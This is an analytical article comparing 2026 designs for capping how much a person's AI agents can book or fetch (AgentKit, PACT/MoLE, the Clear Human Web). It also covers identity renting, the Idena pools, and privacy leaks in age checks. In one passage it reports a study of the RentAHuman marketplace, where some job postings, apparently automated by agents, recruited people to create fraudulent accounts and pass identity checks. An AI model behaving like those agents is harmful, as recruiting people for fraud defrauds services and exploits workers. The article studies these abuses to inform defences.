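To hold a customer with 900 agents to ten slots, a booking service has to choose an anchor, give the agents a way to prove they have it, and keep a count. Three proposals from 2026 combine these steps in designs meant for many sites. AgentKit, from the iris-scanning project World, counts verified people. PACT, which Mozilla is developing with Cloudflare, Chrome and others, builds on existing accounts and subscriptions. The Clear Human Web, by the independent researcher Lorenzo Porcelli, relies on the EU's identity wallet.

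### AgentKit: many agents, one counter

World released a beta of AgentKit in March 2026. It works with x402, the payment standard for agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. MEXC's *World Debuts AgentKit Beta for Human Backed AI Agents* (2026) explains that a site can ask an agent for payment, proof that a person backs it, or both.

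One of the first adopters is Exa, a company that sells web search through a programming interface. Exa's *World AgentKit* describes the procedure:

1. A person whom World has verified registers an agent's wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain. The wallet holds the key with which the agent signs messages and pays. Each wallet needs to be registered only once.
2. The agent requests a search. Exa replies with a price and a challenge.
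3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's key and sends the request again.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook. The result is a "humanId", a value that stands for the person without naming them.
5. If that person has free requests left this month, Exa runs the search. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Each person gets 100 free searches a month and another 100 free requests for the contents of web pages, shared among all their agents. Someone with 900 agents therefore still gets only 200 free requests. Under the instructions Worldcoin publishes for agents, any site that offers a free trial likewise counts uses per human, not per agent. Sites can also give verified people's agents free access or a percentage discount.

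If the booking service used AgentKit, it would find the same humanId behind all 900 wallets and could refuse the eleventh booking. Registering another thousand agents wouldn't help the customer, because their bookings would count toward the same limit, and getting another ten slots would require another verified person.

Exa's version doesn't refuse anyone, though. Unregistered agents and agents that have used up the free allowance pay the normal price. A booking service that copied this could enforce the earlier idea of charging each person $50 for every slot after the first ten, because a customer couldn't lower the bill by spreading the order over many wallets. But a customer who thought the slots were worth $50 could still buy nearly all of them, so a service that wants a firm cap has to stop selling to each person after ten slots and turn unregistered agents away.

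Exa also ignores AgentKit when a request includes an API key, and bills the key's owner as usual. Its cap therefore limits each person's free use but not their total use.

Other adopters have used AgentKit in similarly limited ways. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, reserves its "Verified" browsers for agents that have a person behind them. These customers also need digital dollars to pay for their sessions, according to Browserbase's *AgentKit quickstart*, so the proof is an entry requirement. AgentLair (2026) lets agents with a verified person behind them send three free emails, then charges a cent for each additional one. These services show that the lookup and the shared counter work, but not that a site can ration something scarce this way, since anyone can buy more than the free allowance.

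Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that World has since opened AgentKit to individuals who want to delegate tasks to an agent. These individuals still need a verified World ID, and Axios notes that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

Each site keeps its own count, so a customer can book ten slots at each of 20 services. The services could probably enforce a joint limit, because they all consult the same register and would presumably see the same humanId for each customer. The shared humanId would also let them compare what each person does.

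### PACT: an allowance that starts small and grows

Mozilla starts from a different problem. Many sites would like to admit agents that work for individual users but can't tell them from bots that flood sites with requests, so they block both. In May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Chrome and others began to sketch a solution called PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) at a workshop of the W3C, a web standards body.

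PACT separates the company that knows a user from the site that limits them. Its designers call the company an Anchor, although the scarce thing is the subscription or phone number that the company has checked. "Endorser" is a clearer name for it. The booking service could use PACT as follows:

1. **Endorsement.** A customer pays for a VPN. The VPN company acts as endorser and gives the customer's browser a batch of anonymous tokens called endorsements.
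2. **Exchange.** When the customer first visits the booking service, the browser hands one endorsement to the service's moderator, the party that enforces its limits. The service can be its own moderator. The moderator returns a credential with a starting balance of, say, ten slots.
3. **Use.** The browser presents the credential with each booking. As with an Anonymous Credit Token, the moderator deducts a slot from a balance it can't see and returns an updated credential.

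The moderator can also add to the balance of a customer who behaves well, or withhold the update from one who doesn't. A customer with no suitable endorsement can start with a CAPTCHA or a login, as today.

In July 2026, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published drafts of the underlying protocols, called MoLE. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) specifies that a moderator can refuse an endorsement it has already accepted. Otherwise, a customer who had used up the ten slots could submit the same endorsement again and get ten more.

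One moderator can serve many sites. If 20 booking services shared one, it could give each credential a total of ten slots to use across them. A ban would also apply at all 20. Mozilla acknowledges that large moderators could concentrate power, and relies on each site's freedom to choose its moderator to limit this.

Agents can take part in two ways. An agent can carry its user's credential, so the 900 agents would share one balance of ten slots. The moderator can't tell from the credential whether the user or the agent sent a request, and the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, the company that runs the agents can act as their endorser, and each moderator decides whether to accept its endorsements. If the company issues one endorsement per customer, the 900 agents still share ten slots, but if it issues one per agent, they can book 9,000.

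### Why the weakest endorser sets everyone's limit

An endorser's name can reveal where a visitor has an account, such as at a newspaper or a dating site. PACT therefore has the browser prove that its endorsement comes from someone on the moderator's list without showing who.

This prevents the moderator from adjusting the starting balance to the strength of the anchor. To give a paying subscriber 50 times as much as someone with a phone number, the moderator would have to know which one it was dealing with, and the larger balance would itself reveal the endorser. So everyone has to start with the same balance, and Mozilla accepts that in practice the weakest endorser on the list determines that amount.

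Suppose a site wants to limit page views, and a company that copies web pages values each page at a hundredth of a cent. A phone verification costs the company ten cents, and a subscription costs it $5. If the site knew which anchor a visitor had used, it could safely allow up to 1,000 pages per phone number and 50,000 per subscription, because the pages would be worth no more to the company than the anchor cost. Since the site doesn't know, it has to limit subscribers to 1,000 pages too. It could stop accepting phone numbers and raise the limit to 50,000, but people without a subscription would then have to start with a CAPTCHA or a login.

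When a booking slot is worth $10, even one is worth more than a phone verification or a month's subscription, so extra endorsements are profitable at any starting balance. If the service accepts phone numbers and starts everyone at ten slots, a customer can get 900 slots in total by buying 89 extra verifications for $8.90.

The moderator could slow down a customer with 90 credentials by starting each credential at one slot and raising the balance over time. But agents can wait and behave well on 90 credentials as easily as on one, so a customer who prepared early would still end up with 90 trusted credentials. The moderator could also accept only strong endorsers. If it accepted just one, as Schlesinger and colleagues note, the endorser's identity would no longer be hidden. A list of ten banks would be a reasonable compromise, if ten banks were willing to take part.

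To find out which endorsers are weak, PACT's designers propose that browsers attach an encrypted note identifying the endorser. Several servers would jointly tally these notes, so that the moderator learns how much abuse came through each endorser but not who endorsed any one visitor. This helps the moderator remove an endorser from the list after the abuse has happened.

### How many endorsements one person can collect

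Under PACT, the most a person can start with is the starting balance multiplied by the number of endorsements they can get. Mozilla says endorsements shouldn't be too easy to accumulate, but leaves the number to each endorser.

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the drafts' two ways to endorse someone. In one, the endorser blindly signs a nullifier that the client has chosen, and the client can redeem the endorsement once. Because each endorsement has its own nullifier, a customer with a batch of 20 could apparently redeem them all at the booking service, as drafted, and get 20 credentials, or 200 slots. An endorser could prevent this by giving each user only one endorsement per epoch, but then each user could approach only one moderator in that time.

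The other method uses digital identity documents that people may already hold, such as those in an EU wallet. The client proves that it has a valid document from an accepted issuer, and the document yields exactly one nullifier per epoch. The issuer doesn't have to take part. But Schlesinger and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, there is no limit on the number of endorsements one client can get, presumably because nothing then limits how many copies of a document a client holds.

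Porcelli objects that this nullifier doesn't depend on the site. If a client uses the same document at two moderators in one epoch, the moderators can match the nullifiers and link the client. To avoid this, the client has to stay with one moderator per epoch. The objection is sound for this method but weaker against the other, where a client can give each moderator a different endorsement.

Much of PACT is unfinished. Schlesinger and colleagues say their protocols are not final, and the document meant to define the first method's cryptography is incomplete. A third draft, *MoLE HTTP Transport* (2026), covers how browsers and sites would exchange the messages. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss MoLE, but no working group supports it.

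### The Clear Human Web: k tokens from a state identity

In a single-author preprint, Porcelli proposes opening part of the public web only to clients that a person vouches for. In his design, an issuer accepts the PID, the state-signed identity record in an EU wallet. The design uses existing Privacy Pass tokens and adds nothing to the PID.

Once per epoch, the person's browser requests new tokens from the issuer. The wallet presents the PID and a pseudonym generated for that issuer. The issuer verifies the PID, blindly signs k tokens, and records only the pseudonym and how often the wallet has presented it.

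When the browser visits a participating site, it uses one token to open a session, and the person can then read without using more until the session ends. Each site sets how long a session lasts and how many pages it allows per hour. Only the issuer deals with the wallet, so the sites don't have to register with the authorities, according to Porcelli's reading of EU law.

Agents need no separate rules, because a person can let a program use their tokens, and the program then counts as that person. A site can also choose to provide separate access for crawlers that sign their requests, such as those of search engines.

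The limit follows from the cost of a session. Suppose a site accepts several issuers and issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per epoch. Every session uses up a token that the site hasn't seen, only accepted issuers can sign such tokens, and the tokens expire at the end of the epoch. If N is the number of visitors that one person can appear as at that site in one epoch, then

N ≤ Σkᵢ,

where the sum runs over the accepted issuers. If a session lasts T hours and allows R pages an hour, the person and all their agents can fetch at most

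N × R × T

pages. For example, a site might accept one issuer that gives 30 tokens a month and another that gives 20. A person could then open 50 sessions a month. At 600 pages an hour and one hour per session, this comes to 30,000 pages, or about 33 for each of 900 agents.

A booking service would struggle to use this limit to cap each person at ten slots, because it can't tell which sessions belong to the same person. If it allowed one booking per session, a customer could book up to 50 slots. Requiring five tokens per booking would lower the maximum to ten, but a customer enrolled only with the smaller issuer could book just four, and anyone who spent tokens on browsing could book fewer.

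A token also works once at each site that accepts its issuer. A browser that protects its user's privacy spends each token only once anywhere, so the user has 50 sessions across the whole web. A principal who doesn't mind having their visits linked can reuse the same 50 tokens at each of 20 sites, for 1,000 sessions. A dishonest site can also take a token that a visitor has just spent and spend it at another site, which uses up part of the visitor's allowance at that other site.

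### Two conditions, one of them unmet

Porcelli's bound depends on two conditions, the first of which is that every accepted issuer is honest. An issuer that signs without checking the PID, or signs more than k tokens, breaks the limit at every site that trusts it. Sites could then drop the issuer from their list, and its tokens would stop working. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain that list.

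The second condition is that each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer, because the issuer counts tokens by pseudonym. Today's wallets don't ensure this. Besides the replaceable pseudonyms already mentioned, one phone can hold several wallets that each generate their own, and the current specification doesn't tie the pseudonym to the PID. Someone with m pseudonyms at every issuer can therefore open up to

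m × Σkᵢ

sessions, and nothing limits m. In the example, 18 pseudonyms at each of the two issuers would give 18 × 50 = 900 sessions, enough for every agent to have its own. The customer would have to present the same PID 36 times.

The remedy is a wallet that gives each person a single pseudonym per issuer. Porcelli sees two further steps. In the first, the wallet would prove that it holds a PID without showing the PID, but the issuer would lose the pseudonym it uses for counting and could no longer enforce the limit. The second would restore the limit by giving each person one pseudonym per site and epoch, with no issuer or tokens. The booking service could then keep an ordinary counter for each pseudonym and stop at ten.

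Until then, a site also has little power over someone who misbehaves. It can end the session, but it won't recognise the person when they return with another token. PACT handles this better because a moderator can withhold the updated credential.

The table compares the designs as they stood in October 2026.

| | AgentKit | PACT and MoLE | Clear Human Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A person whose irises World has scanned | An account, subscription, phone number or similar | A state identity record in an EU wallet |
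| Bound | The quota that each site sets per person | The starting balance times the number of endorsements a person can get | Σkᵢ sessions per site and epoch, if each person has one pseudonym per issuer |
| Treatment of agents | A person's registered agents share one counter | Agents carry their user's credential, or their operator endorses them | Agents spend their user's tokens |
| Slots for the customer with 900 agents | Ten, if the site refuses further bookings | Ten for every endorsement | No firm limit with today's wallets |
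| Readiness | In use at a few services | Early drafts with unfinished cryptography | Waiting for wallets, and for a limit on pseudonyms |

### Does a limit need unique people?

The three designs reflect a disagreement about what a limit must be based on. Mozilla argues that bots do harm because they operate beyond human scale, so a site only needs to know that each visitor is subject to its rate limit. The limit can be based on anything an attacker can't cheaply obtain in bulk. World considers this insufficient for scarce goods. Its engineer told DefiLlama that payments can't enforce uniqueness on their own, and that high-demand cases such as ticket sales need both a payment and a verified human.

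Porcelli objects to PACT because an account or a phone number costs an attacker the same as it costs a user. Mozilla makes almost the same observation about paid subscriptions but counts it as a strength. Even if the price is the same, an honest user needs only one subscription and probably has it already, whereas an attacker has to buy another for every extra allowance. Whether that deters attackers depends on what the allowance is worth. In the page-view example, nobody would pay $5 for pages worth ten cents, but in the booking example, $5 buys slots worth $100, so Porcelli's objection holds there.

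The objection also grows stronger as more sites accept the same anchor. A ten-cent phone number that yields 1,000 pages at one site is hardly worth buying. If its endorser issues enough endorsements for 20 sites, the same number yields 20,000 pages, worth $2. To be safe, each site would have to cut its limit to 50 pages, unless the sites all shared one moderator and therefore one balance. PACT's designers want many sites to accept the same endorsements, so they will have to keep the batches small or the starting balances low.

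Porcelli's objection to PACT applies even more strongly to his own design, as long as wallets allow any number of pseudonyms. An attacker with one PID can get another k tokens by presenting it again under a new pseudonym, which costs less than buying a phone number. A state identity reliably limits tokens per person only if the issuer can recognize someone who has already received them.

World's engineer claims that proof of personhood provides "absolute uniqueness", which overstates what any biometric check achieves. His narrower claim about tickets is convincing. A service has to count people if it wants to limit each person to a fair share, and that share is worth far more than a phone number or a subscription. Counting people is unnecessary for a site that only wants to stop one company from copying millions of pages.

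PACT could accommodate both uses, because nothing in its design prevents an issuer of personhood credentials from acting as an endorser. A news site could accept phone numbers and start everyone with an allowance of a few hundred pages. The booking service could start everyone at ten slots and accept only endorsers that give each person one endorsement per epoch. People enrolled with several endorsers would still get several shares.

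## Renting, selling and lending a verified identity

Suppose the booking service accepts credentials only from an issuer that never enrols anyone twice. The customer with 900 agents can then book only ten slots. But if 89 other people let the customer use their credentials, the agents can book 900. Every credential is genuine and within its limit, so neither the issuer nor the service has made a mistake.

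A booking service can't tell a rented identity from one used legitimately. It receives a valid proof from a consenting person whether she lets her own agent book for her or rents out her identity for $5. Porcelli concedes that his design can't distinguish a rented token from a delegated one. A site would have to know who benefits from the booking and whether anyone paid to use the identity, and an anonymous credential reveals neither.

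Adler and colleagues argue that malicious actors would find it difficult to obtain many personhood credentials. The difficulty depends on how willing people are to rent, sell or lend theirs. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Idena.

### Idena's hidden pools

From August 2019, Idena paid people in tradable tokens for regularly passing a puzzle test that everyone took at the same time. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena's transactions and community messages up to May 2022. They report that bots didn't manage to create fake accounts in that period, and they estimate, from anecdotes, that one person could pass the test for at most two or three accounts at once. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens.

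Idena made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20 per cent of each account's rewards as a stake, and withdrawing the stake ended the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the secret key could withdraw the stake right after the sale, leaving the buyer with an unverified account. Instead of buying accounts, operators who wanted many of them paid people to keep taking the test and controlled the keys themselves.

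The first signs were groups of wallets that sent their rewards to the same address at the same time. The money went on to exchanges and never came back. People also found altered versions of Idena's software that hid the secret keys from the people taking the test. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that they ran a "human pool" and had found more than 500 people willing to take part for local currency.

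In March 2021, Idena began to let accounts join declared pools, whose operators ran the necessary computer for all their members. This made the pools visible. It also made shared keys more suspicious, because operators no longer needed members' keys to provide this service. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for four signs that the operator had the keys anyway:

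- Different accounts joined or closed at the same moment, or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator rewards they had earned before joining.
- The operator kept the members' rewards, often sending them to an exchange.
- The operator received the locked stakes when accounts closed.

All 31 pools had the suspicious timing and the transfers of stakes, and 29 clearly had the other two signs. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, leaving 23 separate entities. By May 2022, these entities made up less than 0.6 per cent of the network's distinct participants but controlled at least about 40 per cent of its accounts and about 48 per cent of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 per cent of the accounts. Based on the network's April peak of 15,778 accounts, 40 per cent is roughly 6,300 accounts, or about 270 per entity.

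The true share was probably higher. Ohlhaver and colleagues didn't check the keys of 84 pools with 15 to 100 accounts each, which held another 21.5 per cent of the network. Average wallet balances in those pools were far lower than in family-sized pools, which suggests that their operators were cashing out too.

How much the operators paid is less certain. From January 2020 to May 2022, an account earned $1.60 to $98 per epoch of one to three weeks, with a median of $14. The two largest operators whose origins are known confirmed that they paid people, but the study has no record of the amounts. It assumes that participants earned at least the local median wage, which it estimates at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. That comes to 18 cents and 55 cents for 15 minutes' work, or double that for the 30 minutes the study gives elsewhere. On these assumptions, an operator kept nearly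 all of a typical $14 reward. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them.

Ohlhaver and colleagues call most of these participants "puppets", meaning that they didn't understand what they were giving up. The evidence that operators had the keys is strong, but the evidence about what participants understood is circumstantial. It is largely the absence of the complaints, legal disputes and advertising one would expect if thousands of people had knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts. Whether participants understood hardly matters for a quota, since an operator can take as much with 1,000 willing partners as with 1,000 dupes, but it does affect the remedy. Idena began adding warnings to the test in December 2020, but the pools kept growing.

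In May 2022, accounts outside pools made up only about 27 per cent of Idena's network but had about 89 per cent of the votes, because each pool had a single vote. They adopted a new system in which rewards also depend on how much money an account locks up, which ended Idena's original aim of an equal reward for each person. Two of the three largest networks of pools, which had peaked at more than 1,400 and 1,280 accounts, shut down after this and later rule changes. The falling price of Idena's token may have contributed by reducing what each account earned. The study follows the pools only until August 2023 and leaves the results of the new system to a later essay.

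Other services may be less attractive to such operators. Idena paid rewards that anyone could sell, so an operator could profit from any number of accounts, whereas a booking slot is useful only to someone who can use or resell it.

### Prices for World credentials and hired help

The evidence on resale of World's credentials is thinner. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a press report from May 2023 that people were selling World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya on Chinese social media and shopping sites. They also cite an allegation that a credential once sold for $30. World also gave tokens to verified people, so the buyer may have been paying for those as well as the ability to pass as another person. Still, at that price 89 credentials would cost $2,670, and in the booking example they would obtain slots worth $8,900 in the first month.

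As of December 2023, World planned to let people return to an Orb for a new credential that would cancel the old one, so anyone who bought a credential would risk losing it if the seller went back. World had also proposed a face check on the holder's phone, but admitted in its white paper that the check could not give absolute assurance, because the phone might not run the right software or the camera's input might be false. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect measures against sales to push people from selling to renting, as happened at Idena, because a person who rents out a credential can still turn up for the checks.

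AI agents can now hire people for tasks through RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analysed the 303 job offers publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 (32.7 per cent) came through channels meant for software. People can use these channels too, so the figure doesn't measure how many offers AI systems posted on their own. But some of the posting does look automated. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds.

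The median price was $25 per worker across all the offers except two jokes, although the study's abstract presents it as the price of abusive tasks. Eight offers involved fraudulent accounts, with a median price of $13 and up to 100 places per offer. Another five, with a median price of $4, required workers to register on financial platforms through referral links and pass an identity check. One offer paid $150 for each verified account on a financial platform.

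Few of the places in these offers were filled, though the study's figures on this are inconsistent. One of the researchers completed a small task as part of an application and was never accepted or paid. But one offer of $12 to $15 for creating email and phone accounts drew 87 applications. The study doesn't report any offers for personhood credentials. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that an agent can look for 89 willing people without its principal having to find any of them.

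### When a person will rent

A holder gains from renting out a credential for one epoch if

P > wb + h,

where P is the payment, w is the number of uses the holder has to give up, b is what each of those is worth to the holder, and h is the cost of the trouble and risk. A buyer will pay up to kv for the whole credential, where k is the number of permitted uses and v is what each is worth to the buyer.

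Suppose a slot is worth $10 to everyone. A customer who needs all ten slots won't rent out the credential for less than $100, so the buyer can't profit. Someone who never uses the booking service gives up nothing and will accept any payment above h. The other 99 customers are therefore unlikely to rent out their credentials, but everyone else who is eligible for one might. If h is $5, the customer with 900 agents can rent 89 unused credentials for $445 a month and book another $8,900 worth of slots.

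That is still 50 times the price of 89 phone verifications, but it is too little to protect valuable slots.

People who use only part of their quota can sell the rest. The table assumes that each holder uses two slots a month, that the trouble of renting out an identity costs the holder $5, and that the buyer wants 890 extra slots.

| Quota per person | Slots each holder can spare | Holders needed | Minimum total cost | Cost per slot |
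|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 445 | $11,125 | $12.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 890 | $4,450 | $5.00 |
| 10 | 8 | 112 | $560 | $0.63 |
| 50 | 48 | 19 | $95 | $0.11 |

Quotas that most people leave unused are cheap to buy. With a quota of 50, the buyer mostly gets slots that nobody else wanted, for a few cents each. If the quota is only two, the buyer has to pay holders for slots they would have used, which costs more than the slots are worth. Rentals also undermine operators that, like Anthropic, rely on most people staying well below their limits.

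Porcelli argues that renting has a natural price, because every token a person rents out comes from their own quota. But he expects issuers to set the quota, k, well above what people need for reading. A reader who needs 20 of 50 tokens loses nothing by selling the other 30. He says if k were one, there would be "nothing to sell but oneself". Even then, people could cheaply sell their single appearance at a site they never visit.

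The length of the epoch matters because people don't know what they will need. Suppose an online advice service allows each resident one consultation a year. A consultation is worth $200 to someone who needs it, and each resident has an even chance of needing one during the year. Renting out the year's quota then costs a resident $100 on average. If the service instead allows one consultation a month, the chance of needing it in a given month is about 5.6 per cent, so renting out a month's quota costs only about $11 on average. But if the service allows 12 consultations a year under either epoch, a yearly epoch helps the buyer, who can get all 12 in one deal and pay the holder for the trouble once instead of 12 times.

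When an operator must pay rent for each identity every epoch, the cost of posing as many people grows over time. Under the C(s,T) result, a lasting deterrent requires this growth. Operators on Idena faced such a recurring cost every one to three weeks, but it was too low to stop them.

A credential that works at many sites can be harder or easier to rent. People may hesitate to hand over one that also opens their bank account, but they risk much less if they can lend it for a single site they don't use. A buyer who pays $5 for access to 20 sites also spends only 25 cents per site.

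### What the deterrents cost

An issuer or operator can make renting less attractive by raising h or lowering k. Both changes also affect people who use their own credentials or let their own agents use them.

**Fresh face checks** require the holder to be present, which makes an outright sale much less useful. But Idena's operators could already get people to turn up on schedule. If each booking required a ten-second check, 890 bookings would take about two and a half hours of other people's time. It would be harder for the buyer to have each person available when an agent wanted to book. Honest customers would have the same problem, since an agent that found a free slot at 3 a.m. would have to wake its principal. People without a working camera might be shut out. A monthly check would let an honest customer's agent work alone for the rest of the month, but it would also let a renter's agents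 do so.

**Secrets that a buyer could steal** put the risk of a deal on the seller, rather than on the buyer as Idena's stake did. Porcelli mentions a token design in which a seller who helps a buyer spend tokens risks losing the secret behind them. This could deter deals between strangers if the secret protects something valuable, but it does little to stop lending within a family, and it makes theft more harmful to honest holders. If an agent on a company's servers needs the secret, its principal has to trust the company as much as a seller would have to trust a buyer. Lawful delegation would be safer if the principal's own device kept the secret and gave the agent only a limited permission, but a principal could give that permission to a buyer's agent too.

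Another design that Porcelli cites reveals the identity of a token's owner if the token is used more than N times at one site. A buyer who stays within the limit exposes nobody, but a seller who keeps using the credential risks pushing the combined total over the limit, for example by booking three slots while the buyer books ten. A seller who doesn't need the service can easily avoid this. As with the rate-limiting nullifier, an honest principal could be penalized by accident if two agents fail to coordinate.

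**A small quota** requires no new technology, as the table shows, and the service doesn't need to know why someone is using a credential. It works best when people have similar needs. If most customers need two slots but some need ten, a limit of two makes renting unprofitable but also denies the second group most of what they need. Their agents can't get them more slots, because a delegated agent has the same limit. The operator could allow exceptions for people who show a greater need, but it would have to learn more about them, and people might rent out the exceptions.

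Legal penalties deter renting only if they outweigh the payment after allowing for the chance of being caught. If the authorities catch one rental in 100, the fine for a $5 rental has to exceed $500, and if they catch one in 1,000, it has to exceed $5,000. Anonymous credentials make rentals hard to detect because a site can't name the holder or link them to a payment. Penalties for sellers would also fall on people like Idena's participants, who may not have understood the arrangement. A law would need to define renting narrowly enough to exclude a son who books for his mother or a company that runs a customer's agent for a fee.

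The authorities could avoid some of these problems by targeting buyers and marketplaces. One buyer who recruits 89 people leaves more evidence than any one of the 89, and honest holders have no reason to advertise for other people's credentials. Bans can stop vendors from selling openly, as Russia's ban on third-party registration did. Marketplaces could also screen job offers. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules, which together flagged 52 of the 303 offers, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after classifying the same offers, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once recruiters changed their wording.

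## What per-person limits cost in privacy and access

Operators could catch more rented credentials if they knew more about the people behind them. Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026) warn that because anonymous credentials can't reveal such lending, the authorities that issue them may settle for designs with weaker privacy. Honest users would then reveal more about themselves because other people rent credentials. Per-person limits also disadvantage people who can't get a credential at all.

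### Who learns what

Porcelli's Clear Human Web is a good test case because it tries to reveal only that a person is behind a visit to a site. An issuer checks the person's state identity record (PID) and blindly signs tokens for visiting sites. Porcelli examines what seven adversaries could do. The table leaves out renters and delegated programs, which threaten the per-person limit more than privacy, and adds the issuer acting alone.

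| Who | What they see | What they can work out |
|---|---|---|
| One site | A token, a network address and a session cookie | Which issuer vouched for the visitor, and which visits share an address |
| Several sites together | The same from each site | Which of their visitors share an address |
| The issuer | The PID, a pseudonym and the time of each refill | How often the holder of that PID collects tokens |
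| A site and the issuer together | All of the above | Who the visitor might be, if a refill came just before the visit |
| The state | Its own register, plus the issuer's records if it runs the issuer or obtains them | Which people hold tokens and how often they refill |
| A network observer | The addresses, destinations, times and sizes of messages | Which addresses contact the issuer, and which sites each address visits |

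The issuer asks for the PID without the holder's name or any other detail. But the signed record is recognisable from one refill to the next, and a state with access to the issuer's records can match it with its own register to learn who has enrolled. The state still can't tell from those records what anyone reads, because the issuer never sees the finished tokens.

Sites can't count people by pooling their tokens. If three sites each had 1,000 visitors last month, they can't tell from the tokens where the total falls between 1,000 and 3,000 people.

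People who use agents also have to trust the platform that runs the agent, which has their account and instructions and can see which sites the agent visits. Anonymous tokens hide none of this from the platform, although they can hide the customer from the sites.

### Leaks that remain when the cryptography holds

Network addresses are the most obvious leak. If two sites get visits from the same home network address within five minutes, their operators can guess that the visits came from the same household, even though the tokens have nothing in common. Porcelli proposes using Tor to fix this, but his design doesn't include it yet, so it offers no more privacy against a network observer than the ordinary web does.

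Timing can greatly reduce the number of people a token could belong to. Suppose 100,000 people each refill once in a 30-day month, and the issuer uses the same key for all of them. A token spent at the end of the month could belong to any of the 100,000. But only about 2.3 people refill each minute on average, so if a site and the issuer know that a visitor refilled in the minute before the visit, they have just two or three candidates.

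Browsers can avoid this by collecting tokens well before they need them, but a dishonest site can take such a token and use it elsewhere. A browser can prevent that theft by requesting a token tied to one site. It then has to refill at the moment of the first visit, however, and that timing lets the issuer and the site match the request to the visit. Porcelli makes stored tokens the default, accepting some risk of theft in return for better privacy.

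A dishonest issuer could also sign each person's tokens with a different key, which would link every token to its owner. Browsers can prevent this by accepting only the key the issuer publishes for everyone.

The issuer's name is harder to hide. If each EU country has its own issuer, a token reveals the visitor's country. A Danish local news site with only one reader from Malta could easily link that reader's visits, however random the tokens were. Mozilla sees a similar danger in letting sites learn which organisations can vouch for a visitor. Ten possible endorsers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough to single out many visitors to a small site. PACT hides the endorser, but this means giving everyone the same starting balance.

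Identity records in the wallets have a less visible weakness. The EU wallet under development uses batches of single-use copies so that sites can't recognise a record they have seen before. The state's issuer produces the random-looking values and the signature in each copy. Researchers already knew that a dishonest issuer could keep every copy and compare them with what sites receive, but some dismissed this as too cumbersome to happen.

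*Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that avoid the bulk comparison. The issuer departs from the protocol in a way that users can't detect, which lets anyone with a short tracing key identify the holder of a credential they check. This could work, for example, if the issuer encrypted each holder's number and used the result in place of a random value. A site with the key could then decrypt the number. Burmeister and colleagues also propose lightweight fixes that wallet designers could use to close this gap.

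Porcelli's tokens are safe from this attack because their issuer signs them blind. But the wallet still has to show a copy of the PID at each refill, and a state could mark those copies. The token issuer could then recognise people even if each copy were used only once, though it couldn't follow them to the sites they visit.

### What identity checks have collected so far

Few services ration anything by verified person yet. The closest large-scale example is age checks, in which websites ask visitors for identity documents. These checks only have to establish a visitor's age, not whether the same person has already registered.

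Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026), in *Papers, Please*, measured how common these checks are in the United States, where 25 states had passed laws requiring them for content "harmful to minors". In August 2025 they tried to load the home pages of a million popular sites from Texas and Georgia, which had such laws in force, and from New York, which didn't. The pages of 780,391 sites loaded from all three states, and they searched the code of those pages for signs of more than 60 companies that offer checks.

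| | Georgia | Texas | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a detected provider | 1,650 | 1,602 | 619 |
| Sites using Yoti, the largest provider | 991 | 994 | 45 |
| Share of self-labelled adult sites with a check | 13.8% | 14.2% | 0.7% |

The figure of about 14 per cent is a lower bound, because the researchers looked only at home pages and their software missed some checks. When they examined 200 self-labelled adult sites in the Georgia data by hand, they found age checks on only 48 (24 per cent), of which the software had caught 32.

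Yoti appeared on more than 60 per cent of the sites with checks in Georgia and Texas. In Georgia, 915 of its 991 sites seem to belong to two companies, so it has fewer customers than its share of sites suggests. But visitors to all these sites send their data to the same provider, which matters more for privacy.

Depending on the method, visitors gave Yoti a photo of their face, photos of an identity document or their card details. With a face photo, Yoti also collected details such as the device's memory, processor type and browser version. Minocha and colleagues think these details, combined with the network address, are probably enough to identify a device. Outside services that look up network addresses learned that someone at a given address was using Yoti. If a visitor paid by card, the payment company Stripe received the name of the site the visitor was trying to enter. Georgia Tech's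 *Papers, Please*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that Yoti says it has since fixed the Stripe leak, but the researchers haven't confirmed this.

Even with all this data, the face check could be fooled. The researchers wrote a browser extension that replaced the camera's picture with a prepared selfie, and Yoti accepted it.

A well-designed personhood credential would avoid some of these problems, because the issuer checks the person without knowing which site they want to visit. But the issuer has to keep data for longer than an age checker, which can delete everything once it has an answer. To allow only one credential per person, the issuer needs a record that lets it recognise a second application, such as an iris code or a mark against an identity number.

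Handling exceptions can put privacy at greater risk than the normal process. Yoti says it deletes data as soon as most checks are complete, but it keeps photos from abandoned document checks for 25 hours, and a manual review can take up to 28 days. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had compromised one of its customer-service contractors. Discord said that the breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to review appeals over users' ages. An issuer of personhood credentials would also need an appeals process for honest applicants whom it mistakes for duplicates, and would probably ask them for documents.

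### Rulings on World's iris scans

Most of the official decisions on World concern how it collected and stored data.

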